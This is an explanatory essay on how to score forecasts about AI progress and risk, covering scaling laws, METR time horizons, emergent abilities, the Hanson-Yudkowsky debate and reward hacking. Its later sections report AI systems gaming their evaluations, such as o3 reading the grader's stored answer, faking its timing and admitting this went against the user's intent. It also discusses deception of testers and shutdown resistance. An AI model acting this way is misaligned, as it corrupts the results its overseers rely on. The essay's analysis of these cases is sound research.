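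John Worrall, another philosopher in the dispute, distinguishes between evidence that supports a theory's central idea and evidence used only to fill in a detail the theory left open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour. An experiment can fix the wavelength of one colour, but using it for that purpose doesn't support the idea that light is a wave. Similarly, suppose somebody thinks AI models will start deceiving people above a certain level of ability, but doesn't say which level. If a model then deceives its testers and the person uses that result to set the level, the result doesn't show that ability caused the deception. A proper test would be whether a second model starts deceiving people at the same level.

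### When a prediction fails

Even a failed prediction can be hard to interpret, because no theory predicts anything by itself. It needs further assumptions about the conditions and the instruments, and when the prediction fails, the theory's supporters can blame one of those assumptions. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some things gain weight as they burn, a few proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Popper wrote that a theory can always be rescued this way, but that doing so lowers its scientific standing.

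Some rescues are legitimate, though, including one in Popper's favourite example. Two expeditions photographed the 1919 eclipse, and one of the three sets of results seemed to refute Einstein. The astronomers discarded it, saying that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends them because they had evidence about the mirror, but the philosopher Robert Hudson argues that there were reasons at the time to doubt their explanation. A novice trying to judge whether an excuse is fair may therefore find that specialists still disagree about it a century later.

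Stating predictions as probabilities helps somewhat. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance has left 10 per cent for everything that might go wrong, including bad luck, broken equipment and mistaken side assumptions. If the event doesn't happen, the drop from 50 to 20 per cent in the earlier example already allows for these possibilities. A plausible story about what went wrong therefore shouldn't reverse the drop, although independent evidence that this particular thing did go wrong could.

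A novice can also ask what else would be true if the excuse were true. For example, if developers had trained away a model's resistance to being switched off, copies from before that training should still resist. If a model scored well on a benchmark because its training text contained the problems, it should do much worse on problems written afterwards. If the person offering the excuse can't name any such check, the novice should record a miss. This procedure is harder to apply to Bostrom's treacherous turn, because the theory predicts, among other things, that a weak system will behave well.

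## Who foresaw the pace of AI progress?

The first step in the argument for catastrophe is that AI systems will become very capable. People with very different views of the danger have published forecasts with dates about this step. One basis for such forecasts is a 2020 finding about how language models improve as developers make them larger.

### What the scaling laws predicted

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. They also varied the amount of training text, from 22 million to 23 billion words or pieces of words. They measured each model's *loss*, which shows how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The loss for each word is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, without the minus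 sign. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in ten gives 2.3. The model's loss is the average over a large amount of text.

The loss followed a *power law*. For model size, the formula was

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model was small or large to begin with. Training text and computing power gave curves of the same form, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, so anyone with a ruler can extend it to models that nobody has built yet.

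On that line, which has an exponent of 0.050, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Kaplan and colleagues noted these diminishing returns themselves, and said the line must eventually flatten because nobody can predict language perfectly. They estimated very roughly that their formulas would contradict each other at about a trillion parameters. Later researchers got better fits by adding a constant to the formula, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024). Different experiments can also give different slopes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

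Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, but not what the model will be able to do. Loss could fall by 5 per cent because the model got slightly better at guessing common phrases, or because it learned some arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to an economy, where you can't tell from smooth overall growth which technologies are behind it. Anyone who used the laws to forecast when AI would write software had to add an assumption about how loss relates to that ability.

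### From error rates to hours of work

The best-known attempt to measure AI ability directly comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, and AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* and forecasts the trend that METR measures, has its office one floor above METR's. This may matter to a novice who considers experts' interests when deciding whom to trust.

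METR asks skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls on tasks that take people longer. The point where this curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's *time horizon*. A horizon of 12 hours means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. It doesn't mean the model works for 12 hours, or that it could replace a person for that long.

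| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
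| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In March METR issued a correction that lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. (OpenAI makes the GPT models and o3, and a rival company, Anthropic, makes the Claude models.)

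The measured speed of the trend depends on the start date. In the January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The measurements also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set that month, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

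If we start from Claude Opus 4.5, the three rates predict horizons of about 15, 24 and 48 hours for early September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), these measurements show that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the fastest of the three rates came closest. The comparison is rough, because METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks in the meantime.

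Even people who knew these figures well guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a 20 per cent chance to anything above about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar underestimate for tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. The forecasters had expected the horizon on these tasks to pass 7 minutes by 2028, but when they tested Astra they estimated that it was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

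A single scoring decision can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If time horizons double every 131 days, the difference equals about 20 months of progress. METR did not consider the figures robust.

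Equal distances on METR's chart may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls within that easier range.

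### Did deep learning hit a wall?

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He argued that the scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding, and that predicting words well isn't the same as understanding them. He also thought the field might already be approaching diminishing returns. Much of this was compatible with what Kaplan and colleagues had written, since their formula implies diminishing returns at every size. The title suggested a riskier prediction, that AI built this way would soon stop getting much better.

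Marcus set no date and named no test, so novices have to choose their own standard. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT, released later in 2022, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. Less than four years later, the horizon was about a work week. Unless METR's chart is wildly wrong, that increase does not count as hitting a wall.

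Marcus has a better case if he meant only that making models bigger would stop producing gains. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave a very uncertain best guess that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Training by reward has driven gains in coding and mathematics since then, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So Marcus may have been partly right about the method, but anyone who read him in 2022 and expected AI to stall would have been wrong.

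In 2025 Marcus discussed METR's chart in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He praised the care that went into the tasks but rejected the conclusions people drew. He singled out a claim that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks that take people over an hour. The 12 months have passed, but "reasonable" and "messiest" are so vague that either side could claim to have been right.

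### A gold medal in mathematics

Christiano expects fairly smooth progress towards very powerful AI, and Yudkowsky expects more surprises. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which these views would lead to different odds. They chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six problems for school students.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he put the chance of an AI meeting the challenge below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16. They used the challenge's existing rules, which required developers to publish the AI before the contest began. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was a foolish obstacle and said his forecast was only about whether the technical ability would exist.

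Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff, in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, from 30 to 50 per cent. Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit", which is a doubling of the odds, because his forecast of 16 per cent divided by Christiano's 8 gives a likelihood ratio of 2. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92 divided by 84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour.

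But he didn't think the question revealed much about the nature of intelligence. When a commenter objected that observers shouldn't double their relative trust in Yudkowsky over one result, Christiano largely agreed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully. Yudkowsky stressed that they had reached this question only after he named several outcomes that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. One was the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, which would take much longer to settle.

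In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market resolved the question as yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but both had thought a gold medal unlikely, as had forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. On this one question Christiano's Brier score is about 0.85 and Yudkowsky's about 0.71, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50 per cent.

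The medal itself may also have been partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by the coach of the American team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 points and the sixth, which neither model solved, at 50. Google's system had already solved a 30-point problem from another contest that May. Christiano had pointed out in 2022 that with four Olympiads to choose from, one was fairly likely to be easy. He separately forecast a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which the models failed to do in 2025.

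### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In the introduction to *AI 2027*, he and his co-authors say the story got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. They say it correctly predicted models that reason in writing, American restrictions on AI chip exports, and $100 million training runs. These predictions are impressive because few people were discussing such things in 2021, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose the examples themselves.

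The same team checked *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, much more systematically. In early 2026 they reviewed its forecasts for 2025, published a spreadsheet of the numerical ones and concluded that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, they had forecast a score of 85 per cent on a coding benchmark by the middle of 2025, and the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. They had expected the leading company to be worth $500 billion by June, and OpenAI reached that value in October. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

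The 65 per cent depends on how the team combined 15 separate forecasts. Seven were about computing power, and the team didn't want these to dominate, so they averaged within each category first. They would have looked better using a simple average of all 15, which gives 75 per cent, or the median, which gives 84.

They judged their forecast of METR's time horizons more generously. Progress had reached only 66 per cent of the pace on the graph they published in 2025, but they said that the graph contained an error and that their actual model had been almost exactly right. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum user had already used the published graph to argue that GPT-5 was strong evidence against the scenario. Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging forecasts by what was written at the time, and by that standard this one was a miss. The corrected model would be useful evidence if it predicted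 later results.

The authors graded most of their qualitative predictions as on pace, but admitted that some were easy because they were already true at publication. They also admitted that they had been wrong to expect one company to lead the others by three to nine months, and put the actual lead at no more than two months.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could replace all of a leading company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

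### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most important forecast in *AI 2027* was that AI would speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up the research further. People call this *recursive self-improvement*. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. When the authors graded their predictions in early 2026, they thought this part was behind schedule.

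In November METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess was that overall progress had about doubled in speed (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

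The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these results are several months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. If he is right, progress went from behind that forecast to ahead of it in under a year. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Evidently, people who worried about AI did not always forecast its pace well.

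Evidence from ordinary research work looks less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents doubled their completion rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. That is a quick improvement, but it suggests a horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks.

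Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures like these that the famous charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He still calls the forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many cases. The gap may exist partly because benchmarks favour tasks that software can mark. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes this objection to METR's tasks, and adds that they don't involve working with others and seldom penalise mistakes.

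METR's November tests included some work that needs more judgement, and the models did badly on it. Newsroom America reports, for instance, that the models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. These results fit the view he shares with Narayanan better than they fit a simple extension of METR's trend line, but they don't yet show that the wider economy will take decades to catch up.

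### Whom does fast progress favour?

The capability sceptics, who expected AI to slow down or stall, have predicted worst so far. Their errors don't mean that the worried side has won, because worry about AI doesn't always go with expecting rapid progress. Kokotajlo and Cotra are worried, but Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also expect rapid progress and reject the argument for catastrophe. Marcus, the best-known sceptic, has his own fears about AI.

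Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice gives a 40 per cent chance to AI stalling, 30 per cent to AI advancing quickly and escaping control, and 30 per cent to AI advancing quickly while developers fix its faults. Suppose also that fast progress up to 2026 had a 20 per cent chance on the first view and an 80 per cent chance on each of the others. After seeing that progress, the novice should give the first view about 14 per cent and the other two about 43 per cent each. The evidence matters to someone who had doubted that AI would get this far, because it raises their belief in the dangerous outcome from 30 to 43 per cent. But it raises their belief in the safe outcome by the same amount, so the novice should still consider Kokotajlo and Barnett equally likely to be right.

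Recursive self-improvement might better distinguish Barnett and colleagues' argument from Rodriguez's. Barnett and colleagues rely on developers finding and fixing problems as they go, and Rodriguez points out that if each model helps build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that each one is safe. But before counting a speed-up at Anthropic against Barnett and colleagues, a novice would need to know how likely they thought it was and whether they expected AI to speed up the safety checks too.

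## Do new abilities arrive suddenly, and who said they would?

How much time developers have to fix an AI system's faults depends partly on how suddenly its abilities arrive. If models learn to deceive people gradually, early ones would lie clumsily, testers would catch them, and developers could work on the fault while it was still fairly harmless. But if one model can't deceive anybody and the next one reliably fools its testers, there is no clumsy stage to learn from. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to fix problems as they go, which is easier if progress is gradual. Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity gets only one critical try, has long expected at least one very sudden step.

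A change can be sudden and still predictable. Water starts to boil abruptly, but at a temperature anyone can look up. Developers could prepare for a sudden new ability if they knew roughly when it was coming, so the worst case is an ability that is both sudden and unforeseen.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent examples of this worst case. They call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and they conclude that nobody could have predicted it just by extending the smaller models' results. On a graph, the score stays near the level of guessing as models grow, then climbs well above it past a certain size. (Other researchers call an ability emergent if developers never explicitly trained for it, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points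 out. Such an ability could arrive gradually, so a forecast of "emergent abilities" may come true in one sense and fail in the other.)

Adding three-digit numbers is a well-known case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, but one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

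Even developers have mistaken a model's failure for a limit of its design. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google later did better than guessing with a much larger model of broadly the same design.

Wei and colleagues warn that risks, possibly including inadvertent deception, could emerge in the same way. They think the model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks, a Google model with 62 billion parameters did better than random guessing, though older models with 137 billion and 175 billion parameters had not, perhaps because it had better training data.

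### Ten tokens in a row

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If each token has the same independent chance p of being right, the chance of earning the point is p^10.

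| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, raising accuracy per token from 80 to 95 per cent raises the share of correct answers from about 11 to about 60 per cent. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls steadily from 2 to 0.5. The strict rule makes small models look especially bad, since a model with 50 per cent accuracy per token would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

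The three-digit sums roughly fit this explanation. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, full scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent imply that the models got about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of single digits right. The first increase in size was about one doubling and the second nearly four. Per doubling, the full score rose by about 6 points and then 19, which looks like a leap, but the digit score rose by about 19 and then 13. (Real digits aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit about tokens.)

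Schaeffer and colleagues also drew predictions from their explanation and tested them on GPT-3 models. Improvement in arithmetic became smooth when they gave partial credit, and with more questions, even the small models scored better than chance. Among the claimed cases of sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 per cent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made image models appear to gain sudden abilities by marking them more harshly.

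Wei and colleagues had already conceded that strict marking can hide gradual gains. They thought this did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the answer has no intermediate steps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing. With two options, a model gets no credit for giving the right answer a 49 per cent probability and full credit for giving it 51 per cent.

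In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a university news article, Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". That goes further than his paper, which states that language models may still have emergent abilities. The conclusion also depends on which scoring rule matches the danger. A break-in that takes ten correct steps fails if one of them is wrong, so the attacker's success rate follows the middle column of the table. Defenders could foresee a rise in that rate only if somebody had measured success on each step and knew how many steps an attack needed.

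Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Measured by the number of wrong tokens, this is a small mistake, but the answer is off by 7,000.

### What later studies left of both claims

Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports how models at different stages of training scored on two large multiple-choice exams. Performance rose sharply only once the models' loss, their error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain point. This was true of accuracy and also of two smoother measures, the Brier score and the probability the models gave to the right answer.

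Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think chance explains much of the suddenness. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add long numbers, varying only the random choices in training among models of the same size. At some sizes, the models split into two groups. One group could add numbers longer than any they had trained on, and the other could not. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result flipped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

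Developers usually train only one model at a given large size, so they see only one of the outcomes that chance could have produced. If Zhao and colleagues are right about large models too, the best possible forecast might be that the next one has a 30 per cent chance of gaining some ability. One release could neither confirm nor refute that forecast. Repeating the experiment with large models would cost too much, so their evidence comes from small models and from partly retrained copies of existing models.

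Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that compared thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence for gradual change than it seems, because an average over many different models can look smooth even if each kind improves suddenly at a different size.

Many abilities are hard to forecast, whether or not they improve smoothly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 per cent). On some of the other 28, scores fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse, so not all of them were sudden leaps. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, say that better measures remove some, but not all, of the irregularity. They also found that insufficient testing can hide a real trend.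 In their small models, the scaling law for loss was invisible when they tried 4 combinations of training settings for each model size, but accurate when they tried 256.

Forecasts have had some success. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used older models to estimate the highest scores that models could reach with a given amount of computing power. On four of six tests, these limits held for newer models with an error below 2 per cent, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes publicly registered forecasts of when one internal mechanism would appear during training. Predicting this is much easier than predicting when a model could deceive its testers.

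Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the famous jumps, but not all. Wei and colleagues were right that results from small models often fail to show what large ones will do, but their phrase "cannot be predicted" was too strong.

### A steady index made of uneven tests

Overall progress can look much steadier than progress on a single test. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on this index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, while scores on some individual tests have shot up within months.

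These two patterns are compatible. Suppose an index averages ten tests (Epoch's method is more elaborate), and every two months the score on a different test jumps from 0 to 100 per cent. The index would rise by 10 points every two months, even though no test score improved gradually.

A novice can infer from the index's steady rise that overall ability has grown at a rate people could extrapolate. This counts somewhat against predictions of a general leap by now. The index is little help in predicting which abilities will come next, and the one that matters most for safety might be a small part of the index or missing from it. A general speed-up should show in a combined index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have been rising faster since October 2025, which is evidence of such a speed-up at one company.

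A leap on a single test is evidence only that a particular weakness can disappear between one model and the next. So the fact that today's models can't do something is little reassurance that next year's won't. But there are hundreds of benchmarks, and people talk most about the ones where scores jumped, so one leap isn't a sign that every ability is about to leap.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

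In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a debate about a much larger kind of sudden change. It started on a blog, continued in person in 2011, and with later essays fills about 700 pages. Yudkowsky expected an AI to eventually improve itself so fast that within weeks or hours it would be far more intelligent than anything else. He called this "FOOM". Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very quickly, but he thought many AIs and their owners would improve together by sharing and trading innovations.

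Nobody has been able to test the main claim yet. In 2023 a forum post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, tried to score the smaller predictions the two men had made along the way. Its author looked mostly for claims that they had affirmed more than once and that later events had put to a strong test. The author then asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Five claims seemed relatively easy to judge:

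| Yudkowsky's side of the claim | Who did better | The author's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Language models far surpass Cyc and don't need its facts |
| AI will arrive before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little | AI has advanced and brain copying still looks distant, but both men were very unsure |
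| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Designs have converged, and developers reuse parts of trained models |
| Improving one AI won't help others much | Hanson | A better design helps with speech, images and text |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress since 2012 has depended on vastly more computing power |

The author gave Hanson a slight edge, partly because the result on computing power seemed more important than the one on Cyc. It is also relevant to FOOM. Yudkowsky thought that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008. A program that small might improve itself in a basement without anyone noticing. One that needs far more hardware would have to buy it, build it or break into it, which takes longer and is easier to spot. (This matters less if its owner already has a huge data centre.)

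### Which sentences were predictions?

Hanson's three-to-two lead depends on how the third and fourth claims are scored. The author says that the fourth claim mirrors the third, and if we count them as one, the score is tied at two. Several commenters also disputed the third claim. One would have given it to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train new systems without reusing the old ones. Another cited research on combining models by averaging their parameters, but a different commenter objected that this requires models that share their early training. If the third claim goes to Yudkowsky, he wins three to two.

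Commenters also disagreed about what Hanson had predicted. The post treats his praise of Cyc as a mistaken bet on one project. A commenter took it as evidence of his broader view that intelligence would require a lot of custom engineering for different skills. If the commenter is right, the success of deep learning counts against Hanson much more than a mistake about one project would.

In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go without learning from any human games. Yudkowsky said this supported him against Hanson, who had stressed humanity's accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools like AlphaGo Zero. Language models seem to support Hanson's view, since they learn from a large share of everything people have written. The author thought neither man had been clear enough to claim victory.

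Yudkowsky also said later that GPT-3 had vindicated him, because he had argued that one design could work across many subjects. He recalled pointing out that people can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". The author searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. The closest claim the author found was Yudkowsky's that AI was only a few insights away from human level. The author thinks Hanson was closer to the truth if Yudkowsky meant that progress would come from a few big ideas, since it has come from many small improvements, but that Yudkowsky was closer if he meant that a simple design would be enough.

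A later reviewer of the post suggested that if people still seriously disagree about whether a prediction came true, it may have been more like astrology than forecasting. Yudkowsky's disagreement with Christiano about the Mathematical Olympiad is much narrower than his debate with Hanson, but a novice can learn more from it because he and Christiano agreed on the question and wrote down their odds beforehand.

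## Did reward hacking arrive as the early warnings said?

A novice can score the warning about reward hacking more easily than the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because its authors defined the problem and published the warning years before language models could do much useful work. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, and five co-authors listed faults they expected in ordinary AI systems. One was *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on a measure of success by means its designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might block its own vision. They thought the problem would probably become more common as AI systems grew more complex.

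Earlier stories of this kind include Bostrom's in *Superintelligence* (2014), about an AI that has to make people smile and does it by paralysing their faces. Testing that story would require a superintelligence, but anyone could look for Amodei's version in the AI systems of the next few years.

### The boat that never finished its race

The best-known case appeared within months. OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward.

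At first such a program steers more or less at random. When an attempt hits more targets than others, training makes the steering in that attempt more likely. Eventually the boat strays into a lagoon where three targets reappear shortly after it hits them. Circling there earns more points than finishing the race, so training makes circling more likely and then improves its timing. OpenAI's boat kept circling, hitting other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race.

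The boat circled because earning points was different from doing what the researchers wanted, which is the first of the two gaps that Maier and colleagues describe. Nobody had written a rule telling it to circle, and the training procedure worked correctly.

By 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected many such cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells some of them, including one in which a robot claw that was supposed to grab a ball fooled the human observer by hovering in front of the ball. Rogero wrote the survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, so it comes from a party to the dispute. It is a useful guide to the evidence, but a novice should check how it words each finding.

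Language models can learn unwanted behaviour the same way the boat did. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a scoring program meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher marks to answers that mentioned them. Training made those answers more likely, and OpenAI then used some of them to train further models. Something similar can happen without training by reward. Rogero describes AI models that learned to spot pneumonia on chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. The models did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

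After so many examples, almost everyone who builds AI would have expected more reward hacking. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model whose score on a coding benchmark jumped by 20 per cent over a weekend, enough to put it at the top of the public ranking. The staff developing it immediately suspected a reward hack, and one wrote that they needed "reward hacking police".

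Prominent authors on the unworried side also accept reward hacking as a real risk, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to contain it. Even LeCun said of the Hugging Face attack that the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do, which is close to a definition of reward hacking. So the fact that models cheat has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is almost no evidence for either side. Amodei and his co-authors still deserve some credit as forecasters for describing the risk in 2016.

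A novice can learn more from bolder claims about reward hacking. These include claims that models would cheat even when they could tell that nobody wanted them to, and that they would carry on after people told them to stop. Others are that cheating would get worse as models became more capable, turn up in everyday work, or lead to more serious misconduct.

### Cheating that the model can describe

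In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported how OpenAI's model o3 behaved on two sets of tasks in programming and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program for a calculation, and METR's scoring software compared the program's output with a precomputed correct answer. o3's program searched the scoring software for that answer and returned it. It also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly.

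o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on one set of tasks, called RE-Bench, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on the other, called HCAST. On a single RE-Bench task it cheated in all 21 runs. METR suggests that RE-Bench may have invited more cheating because the model could read the entire scoring program, though its tasks may also have been harder. Anyone who quotes "the" rate at which o3 cheats is therefore mostly describing a choice of tasks.

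METR's counts of reward hacking are also uncertain. METR looked for suspiciously high scores and had another model flag suspicious runs, then people reviewed the runs that either method found. Each method missed some cases that the other caught. It is also unclear what should count as reward hacking. In one task, o3 often tried to read answers that weren't actually on the computer. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, but admits that looking for something that doesn't exist isn't clearly cheating.

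The most informative result came after o3 had produced the plan to copy the precomputed answer. METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. The program steering the boat could not have answered that question, because it had no information about races or what people want from them.

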